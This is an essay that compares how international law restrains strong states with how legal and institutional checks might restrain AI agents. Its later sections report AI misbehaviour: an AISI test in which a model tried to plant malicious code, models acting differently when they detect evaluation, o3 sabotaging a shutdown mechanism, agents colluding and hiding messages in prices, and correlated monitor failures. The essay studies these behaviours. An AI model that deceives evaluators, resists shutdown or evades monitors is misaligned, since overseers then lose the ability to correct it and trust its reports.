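When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it said that it was stopping a genocide. Ukraine denied this. Russia had never consented to a general case about the legality of the war, so Ukraine sued under the Genocide Convention, which both countries had signed and which lets the International Court of Justice hear disputes about it. On 16 March the court ordered Russia, by 13 votes to 2, to suspend its military operations immediately. Russia ignored the order. In 2024 the court decided that the convention did not cover Ukraine's complaint about the invasion itself,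 which left only the question of whether Ukraine had committed genocide.

The Security Council could not act either, because Russia vetoed the first resolution. The Council instead called an emergency session of the General Assembly, a procedural step that permanent members cannot veto. Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) counts eight Assembly resolutions on Ukraine since then. They gave Ukraine's supporters a public majority but did not legally bind Russia.

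Another court in The Hague, the International Criminal Court (ICC), tries individuals instead of states. In March 2023 it issued arrest warrants for President Putin and his commissioner for children's rights over the deportation of Ukrainian children. The court has no police, so it relies on its roughly 125 member states to make arrests. Russia, China and the United States are not members.

The ICC's arrest warrant for Putin has restricted where he can travel. He did not attend an August 2023 summit in South Africa because the South African government would have had a legal duty to arrest him. But in September 2024 he visited Mongolia, another ICC member, and its government gave him a ceremonial welcome. Mongolia gets most of its fuel from Russia. The ICC's judges found that Mongolia had broken its duty to arrest him, but they could not impose a serious penalty.

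### The seizure of Venezuela's president

On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela and took President Nicolás Maduro and his wife to the United States to face drug charges. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The American ambassador to the UN, quoted by Just Security, called the raid a "law enforcement operation". Venezuela's representative replied that no state could be "judge, party and executor of the world order", according to the UN (2026).

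The Security Council held an emergency meeting two days later. France said the operation violated the principle against using force, while most other European members spoke of international law without saying that the United States had broken it. By the end of the month, nobody had proposed a resolution, which the United States could have vetoed.

The response had been stronger in the past. When the United States invaded Panama in 1989 and seized its ruler, Manuel Noriega, seven members of the Security Council proposed a resolution condemning the invasion. The United States, Britain and France vetoed it, and the General Assembly then passed a similar text by 75 votes to 20. In 1983, the Assembly had passed a resolution against the US invasion of Grenada by 108 votes to 9.

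Security Council Report suggests why states were quieter in 2026. Some European governments feared losing American support for Ukraine. Colombia, which had asked for the meeting, was trying to calm its own quarrel with Washington. Russia condemned the raid but could be accused of hypocrisy, and Venezuela's remaining government had to get along with the country that had just attacked it. A condemnation would not have freed Maduro, but the silence further reduced the consequences of the breach for the United States.

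The ICJ had no obvious way to hear a complaint, since the United States had withdrawn its general consent in the Nicaragua case. A court in New York is instead trying Maduro, whom the Americans captured. It had scheduled his trial for 2027, according to Law360's *Maduro Gets 2027 Trial Date, Plans To Challenge Indictment*. Prosecutors added torture charges in October, according to PBS News' *Alvin Hellerstein, federal judge who handled cases on Trump, Maduro and 9/11* (2026).

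Maduro argues that he is immune as a head of state. Dodge thinks Maduro faces an "uphill battle" (*U.S. Government Responds to Maduro's Immunity Arguments*, 2026). Montero reports in *Jueza del caso Maduro autoriza reservar documentos de la defensa* that the court will consider the question on 17 December. American courts have held since the nineteenth century that an unlawful capture does not by itself prevent a trial. Noriega's claim of immunity failed partly because the United States had never recognised him as head of state, and it does not recognise Maduro either. A ruling for Maduro would protect him from prosecution but would not hold the United States responsible for the attack.

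### Why most states keep most rules

These cases are famous because they are breaches, and compliance is rarely reported. The American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote in *How Nations Behave* that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all of the time. Every day, airliners cross borders safely, ships pass through foreign straits and governments leave one another's embassies alone.

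Henkin's claim is probably true, but a count of rules kept is a poor measure of restraint. A state could keep 999 rules about post, shipping and air traffic and break the one against invading its neighbours. States also help write the treaties they sign, and may promise only what they already intended to do. If ten countries that each emit 90 tons of a pollutant signed a treaty limiting each to 100, all ten could comply without changing their emissions.

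*Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) explains how a rule can restrain states without a police force. Members of a group can outcast a rule-breaker, which means denying it the benefits of cooperation. Medieval Iceland had courts but no police, and relied on private people to enforce judgments, including sentences of outlawry. International organisations also leave enforcement to their members, who usually carry it out without violence.

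The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, uses trade to enforce its rules. A country that keeps making ozone-destroying chemicals harms everyone, and other countries would gain nothing by making more of them in response. Instead, members may trade certain chemicals only with one another, and they can suspend the trading rights of a member that breaks the rules. The suspension applies to trade with every member, so the offender can't find another buyer among them.

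Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that exclusion has limits. It works badly against a country that is already isolated, as Myanmar was under its military rulers, because others have little left to withdraw. It also can't physically stop anyone. And a large state contributes so much to the common benefits that excluding it hurts everybody else. *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting* (Opinio Juris, 2011) replies that the sanction's real power comes from interdependence, since exclusion hurts only states that need one another.

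Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 severely tested whether international institutions could restrain a great power. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, expelled Russia on the same day as the ICJ's order. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut major Russian banks off from the main international payment-messaging system. The sanctions made the war more expensive, but China and India bought more Russian oil, and Russia was still fighting more than three years later.

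### Trade rulings that large states obeyed

Exclusion has worked best in trade. The World Trade Organization (WTO) can rule that a member has broken its commitments and, if the member doesn't comply, let the injured country raise tariffs in return.

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The WTO's appeal judges ruled against them in November 2003. The European Union had prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods, including products from states that mattered in the coming presidential election, such as citrus fruit from Florida. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December, more than a year early. He said they had achieved their purpose, but the timing suggests that the threat influenced his decision.

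China has also complied with a ruling against it. It had limited exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In 2014 it lost a case brought by the United States, the European Union and Japan, and the next year it dropped its export quotas and duties. By then foreign mines and smuggling had made the limits less useful. In 2025, during a trade conflict with the United States, China introduced new export controls on some of the same metals, citing national security.

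Small countries have much less to threaten with. Antigua won a WTO case against American restrictions on its internet gambling companies, and arbitrators allowed it to suspend $21 million a year of its obligations on patents and copyright. The American economy produced that much in about a minute. According to Hathaway and Shapiro, Antigua had not used this right when they wrote, probably in part because it bought 58% of its imports from the United States and relied on it for military protection. Although the WTO treated the two countries as equals when it judged the case, Antigua had less power to enforce the result.

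A strong state can also disable the court. The United States blocked the appointment of WTO appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case. Since then, a country that loses can often appeal to a body with no judges, and the ruling never takes effect. The United States did this after a panel ruled in 2022 against the steel tariffs President Trump had imposed in 2018. European retaliation had not persuaded Trump to lift them either. The United States was a WTO member both in 2003, when it gave way over steel, and in 2022, when it refused.

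### What happens when researchers count

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest test of whether treaties work. The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to the study leader's account in Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

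Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, the conduct of war, shipping and security mostly did not. They also found that, of the design features negotiators could change, only enforcement mechanisms might make a treaty work better. Their protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, planned the comparisons by subject and by enforcement in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked these patterns out afterwards.

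The finding about enforcement is less certain than the one about trade because negotiators choose which treaties get enforcement mechanisms. They may agree to them mostly when every party already intends to comply, in which case the effects of those intentions would be wrongly attributed to the mechanism. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman say only that enforcement "could lead to" more effective treaties in other fields.

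The method may also miss some successes. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and researchers have evaluated very few of them. Studies often compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that stayed out, which works badly when nearly every country joins, as with the Montreal Protocol. If a treaty changes what all countries consider acceptable, those that stayed out may improve too, and the comparison will show no effect.

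Even so, the review weakens any argument that relies on Henkin's observation alone, because states can keep most of their promises even when those promises have little effect. The review fits Hathaway and Shapiro's account better, since trade is where countries can most easily withdraw a benefit from a partner that cheats. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that trade commitments are an exchange, whereas human rights commitments are not. If a government tortures its own citizens, other governments can't usefully respond by torturing theirs. But the review covers states of every size, so it does not establish that the strongest respond to treaties as the rest do.

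### Which rules bind strong states

Strong states are most likely to keep a rule when somebody they need can punish a breach. Often the threat is to respond in kind. Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows how much this may matter. About one in twenty-five British and American prisoners died in German hands, but more than half of the Soviet prisoners did. Germany had reason to fear retaliation against its own men in British and American camps. Nazi racism also explains much of the difference. Germany had joined the 1929 convention on prisoners of war but the Soviet Union had not, which may also help explain it.

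Reputation has a weaker effect, mainly through allies. In 1991 the United States fought Iraq with the Security Council's approval, and other countries paid nearly nine-tenths of the roughly $61 billion cost. When it invaded Iraq in 2003 without clear approval, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish territory, and the United States paid for most of the war itself. The first war was also easier to support, because Iraq had just invaded Kuwait. Doubts about legality did not prevent the second war, but they probably made it more expensive.

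A state's own courts can be stronger than any international court because officials are used to obeying them, but they protect an international rule only as far as domestic law has adopted it. In 2006 the US Supreme Court held that the military commissions President Bush had set up to try prisoners at Guantánamo Bay violated American law and the Geneva Conventions, so he had to ask Congress for a new law. The ICJ had also told the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexicans whom police had not informed of their right to contact their consulate, and Bush told the states to comply. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that neither the ICJ's judgment nor Bush's instruction bound the states without a law from Congress. Texas then executed one of the men, José Medellín.

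Rivals can hold one another to rules that no court could enforce. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. If one had cheated, the other could have built more warheads. But the treaty depended on both sides continuing to want it. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

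The ban on attacking other countries is harder to enforce through retaliation in kind, because the attacker is usually stronger than its victim. When the United States mined Nicaragua's harbours and seized Venezuela's president, neither country could respond in kind. Both depended on other states to punish the United States, and most of those states had more to lose from a quarrel with it than from leaving the breach unpunished.

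## Whether the conditions that restrained organisations hold for AI agents

The precedent can apply to an AI agent that is unlike a corporation or a state in most respects, as long as the agent meets the conditions that made the checks on them work. The record points to five:

| Condition | A case where it held | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| People can detect a breach | Instruments in power-plant chimneys | Volkswagen's cars, which recognised the test |
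| The agent has something to lose | American exporters facing European tariffs in 2003 | A firm that owns less than the damage it might do |
| It remains the same agent | A sausage-casing factory with a fixed address | A firm that moves dangerous work into a subsidiary |
| Others can match it | The English parties that united against James II | The United States against Nicaragua |
| It does not outgrow the bargain | The East India Company, which still needed the Royal Navy | Daniel Ortega's government in Nicaragua |

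Some organisations also failed because their own people refused to act. That protection disappears when an AI agent does the work itself. The five conditions never guaranteed that an organisation would be restrained, even one with an address, a bank account and employees an investigator could question.

### Detecting a breach

A developer can put many copies of an AI agent in the same situation, change one detail and compare what they do, whereas an inspector can't rerun a company's year. The UK's AI Security Institute ran this kind of comparison after the July 2026 test in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Attacks were no rarer as a result, although the model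 often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Interviews alone would have given an investigator a much too favourable view of the model.

The replays also exposed a weakness in the method. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also described the situation as a test more often. They may be better behaved, or they may only behave better when they detect a test. Kolt cites research showing that AI agents often detect when they are being evaluated and act differently as a result. An AI agent can do this without anyone planning it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test.

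An agent can also pass a test honestly and still have the wrong goal. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained a program on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, and it learned to get there. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program still cleared every obstacle and ran to the right-hand end, ignoring the coin. No training level could have revealed that its goal was wrong, because reaching the right-hand end had always meant reaching the coin.

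Scale makes rare faults matter more. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will do something seriously wrong about 100 times a day. Monitoring the agent in normal use, as the chimney instruments monitored power plants, would catch some of these faults, but people or software would have to read the records of a million tasks a day.

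METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in October 2026 that such methods were not yet good enough. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR agreed as a best guess, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would reveal a higher risk if there were one. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which will not last if developers keep improving them.

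### Something to lose

Courts punish people and companies by taking their money, freedom or licences. An AI agent has none of these, and in law it is somebody's property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that threatening such an agent would achieve little. If an agent shares only 40% of its owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. A misaligned agent can therefore expect its owner to switch it off or retrain it even if it obeys every law, so legal penalties would do little to deter it, just as another fine would not deter a firm that is already bankrupt.

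Their remedy is to let AI agents make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. To see how these rights might help, suppose that people and an AI agent are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each can attack the other or keep the peace. If both keep the peace, each gets 3 points. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side scores more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 when they could have had 3.

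Now suppose that peace also lets the two sides trade, and that trade is worth another 10 to each of them over the years:

| | Agent keeps the peace | Agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | People 13, agent 13 | People 0, agent 5 |
| People attack | People 5, agent 0 | People 1, agent 1 |

Each side now does best by keeping the peace if it trusts the other to do the same. But a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking, so peace depends on that trust.

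The trade has to consist of ordinary bargains, such as computing time in return for a new medicine. No court could enforce a contract in which people and AI agents promised not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be switched off would not help much either. It benefits the agent only at people's expense, so the agent would expect people to withdraw it as soon as they could.

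Trade protects people only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people could still have something to sell even if AI agents became better than them at every task. They imagine an agent that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible with a limited supply of chips. It could repair its own servers, but the chips that controlled the repair robots would not be finding primes. It may therefore prefer to have a human technician do the repairs in exchange for something that takes little computing to produce, such as a vaccine formula. If electricity were the scarce resource, however, people would compete with the agent for it. Salib and Goldstein accept that the agent would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

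An agent that had some use for human work might still not pay people enough to live on. American farms had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. A horse could still pull a plough, but once farmers had tractors, its work was often no longer worth the cost of its feed. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote, but these rights protect them only as long as the law upholds them.

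Kolt warns that giving AI agents rights could backfire, as it sometimes did with corporations, which used their legal powers to shape the law for their own ends. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI agents some rights, including any right to copy or improve themselves freely or to keep their activities private. They note that foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts even though they cannot vote. But these companies can still hire lobbyists, and a rich AI agent could do the same.

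Granting these rights would also take away developers' power to switch off an AI agent immediately, without a court's permission. People have no such power over corporations. Boeing could negotiate with prosecutors for years, and Parliament needed decades to take over the East India Company. Salib and Goldstein would still grant the rights before agents become dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate. They expect people to override the rights if an AI agent does something frightening enough. That may be difficult if many businesses depend on the agents by then. Their case is strongest if conflict with capable, misaligned agents is otherwise almost certain, as their model implies. If developers can reliably correct the agents' goals, people could avoid that conflict without giving up a useful power.

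### Agents that obey without a threat

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey the law even if nobody would punish them for breaking it. Such an agent would be loyal to its user but refuse illegal orders. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". They worry most about governments using such henchmen, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits.

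O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the law already tries to design organisations to obey it. American states grant charters only to corporations with lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a corporation that keeps breaking the law. Directors violate their duty to the company if they deliberately make it break the law, and they must also watch for violations by others. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and Congress can remove a president for serious crimes. O'Keefe and colleagues think designers could go further with AI agents, because they can shape an agent's dispositions and refuse to release one that isn't law-abiding enough.

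Older proposals for law-abiding machines usually required programmers to translate each law into code. Current AI systems can read the laws themselves and look up changes. Kolt reports that simply telling an agent to comply with the relevant law can make it more compliant. But he adds that it is hard to distinguish an agent that accepts the law as binding from one that behaves well only while someone is watching. The proposal therefore needs good detection too, at least while designers check whether their design has worked.

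An agent could also obey every law and still do harm. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system all the world's financial information and laws and telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find many new loopholes, including some that people would never notice. Companies already use human advisers to find loopholes that let them shift profits to tax havens.

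Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, add that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI. One customer moving her savings out of a bank has little effect, but if ten million AI agents moved their users' savings in the same minute, they could bring down a healthy bank without anyone breaking a rule. Many crimes also require intent, and lawyers disagree about what that would mean for a machine. One way around this is to prohibit agents from doing anything that would be illegal if a person did it.

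Law-following agents also restrain a leader only as far as the law does. They would have refused to help Yoon Suk Yeol send soldiers into South Korea's parliament if they understood that his order was unlawful. But they might have helped Ortega, because his judges and legislators had changed the rules in his favour before he used them.

### One agent or many

A court that fines a company knows which company it is fining. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imaginary case in which a court would not know which AI system to penalise. A man lets the AI system Claude speed up his home internet. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from several other companies, and some of those models hire further helpers. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because his network has been using a defence contractor's equipment without permission. Some of the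 helpers no longer exist, and none of the rest accepts responsibility.

Arbel and colleagues use a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why it matters which agent the law punishes. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes while Betty keeps committing them, so the court would have to punish both. AI copies might be like either pair of twins, and nobody can tell which by looking at them.

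In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models treat the survival of their copies as partly their own survival. The models may also have been reacting to the more dramatic wording.

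Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own but AI agents run. It would have a registered number and own the money and computing time that its agents use. An agent could act for it only with a digital key, and the holder of the main key could give others narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. The key would leave a record of every action, so a victim could find the A-corp, sue it and trace its human owners.

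Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop consistent goals of their own. Agents need computing time to act, so those in charge of an A-corp would not want to share the main key with an agent that might use its resources for something else. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money, and the survivors would be stable enough for a fine to affect their behaviour.

The plan has gaps. If an agent's goals differ from its owner's, the owner can take the A-corp's profits, leaving the agent with little to lose. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let a useful agent spend some of the profits on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Copies with a shared goal could also run separate A-corps, so suing one would be like punishing Anna. And owners could put risky work in an A-corp with almost no assets, as companies already do with subsidiaries. Courts could make such owners pay, but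 would have to find them and prove the abuse.

Copying has one benefit for the people in charge, which is that a developer that finds a fault in a model can retrain it and replace every copy the developer controls, whereas a company with a bad culture has to change the habits of thousands of employees. But Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which standard safety training failed to remove deceptive behaviour and made the model look safe. A developer also can't retrain copies that someone else has downloaded.

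### Rivals that might fail together

Other AI agents may be able to match a very capable AI agent even if no person can. Arbel and colleagues hope that many A-corps would profit from trade under the law and would therefore help stop any that turned against the law. Like the balance of power that restrained English kings, this check depends on the rivals acting independently.

AI agents may be much less independent of one another than they look. Kolt expects a handful of underlying models to power most of them, so the same flaw could appear in agents that different organisations use for different jobs. Suppose five AI monitors check an agent's work and each misses a dangerous action 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If all five run on the same model and miss the same actions, they will all miss it once in ten cases.

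Agents can also cooperate against the public without a shared flaw. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments in which AI agents competing in a market divided it among themselves without being told to collude. An auditor who examined one of these agents would find it making money, as its user wanted. Agents can also hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking prices or product descriptions.

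Pierucci and colleagues therefore want to regulate groups of agents as well as train each one. They propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may do what, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty and who reviews the evidence. Software would monitor the agents as they worked and reward or punish them, so that following the rules became their best option. Competition authorities do something similar with companies, but this monitoring could be continuous. It still needs monitors that do not join the collusion and penalties that matter to the agents.

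### When the agent keeps growing

An agent that becomes strong enough can't credibly promise to keep a bargain it made when it was weak. Organisations usually grow slowly enough for others to respond, but AI agents may not. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law may end up regulating much weaker agents than the ones in use.

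Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal could make this worse. An agent could use its earnings to buy more computing power until it no longer feared a fight with people or needed to trade with them. They would attach duties to its rights. It could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it might have to keep records of how it used its computing time. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much it helped the agent escape control, because a breach such as a secret upgrade might do no immediate harm.

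For now, AI agents depend on chips and electricity that people control. Even an unreliable off switch could help deter an agent from breaking the law. In the earlier example of a prize shared between people and an agent, the agent had an 80% chance of winning a fight, so it had reason to break the law. A switch that worked 60% of the time would cut that chance to 32%, low enough to make its legal share of 30 the better choice. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, since this would hurt AI agents far more than people. But Kolt warns that people may become unable to disable agents more capable than themselves, and an agent that expected the switch would have reason to attack it first.

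An agent could also weaken the rules on AI from within government. According to Kolt, a Brazilian city has already used AI to draft a law, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use it to write regulations. An agent that drafts the rules for AI could make them slightly more lenient, and one that enforces them could overlook some breaches. The effect would be much like regulatory capture, but there would be no lobbyist or job offer for anyone to discover. Agents could also write rules so quickly, or make them so complicated, that people no longer knew what the law was.

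### Checking the companies instead

As long as AI agents have no legal standing of their own, the law has to act through the companies that build and use them. These companies are much more like the organisations in the historical record than the agents are, because they have offices, bank accounts, competitors and employees who can talk to journalists.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. So tests can find serious faults before release, and a company will sometimes give up revenue because of them. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the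 tests and made the decision itself. A company in a worse financial position, or with a less stubborn safety chief, might have released the model.

AI companies are starting to give outside evaluators more access. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

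Such access has already changed what evaluators conclude. In its October review, METR said that examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But readers still have to take much of what evaluators report on trust. When METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but a company with something to hide could also give it.

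Unlike bank examiners, who work for regulators that can order a bank to change its practices, METR can only report what it finds. Its staff are also there at the invitation of the company they are judging, which makes cultural capture a risk. The arrangement improves detection and makes judgment somewhat more independent, but it adds no penalty.

Evaluators can create risks too. The British institute ran the July test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, so the test came to involve a real software project and its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It published its investigation, and Anthropic publicly called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organisations admitted an embarrassing failure, which makes it easier for others to avoid repeating it.

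AI companies can still use models they keep off the market. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and some have been hard to contain or control in tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). An unreleased model can still do damage if it escapes the company's control while employees are testing it or using it in their research.
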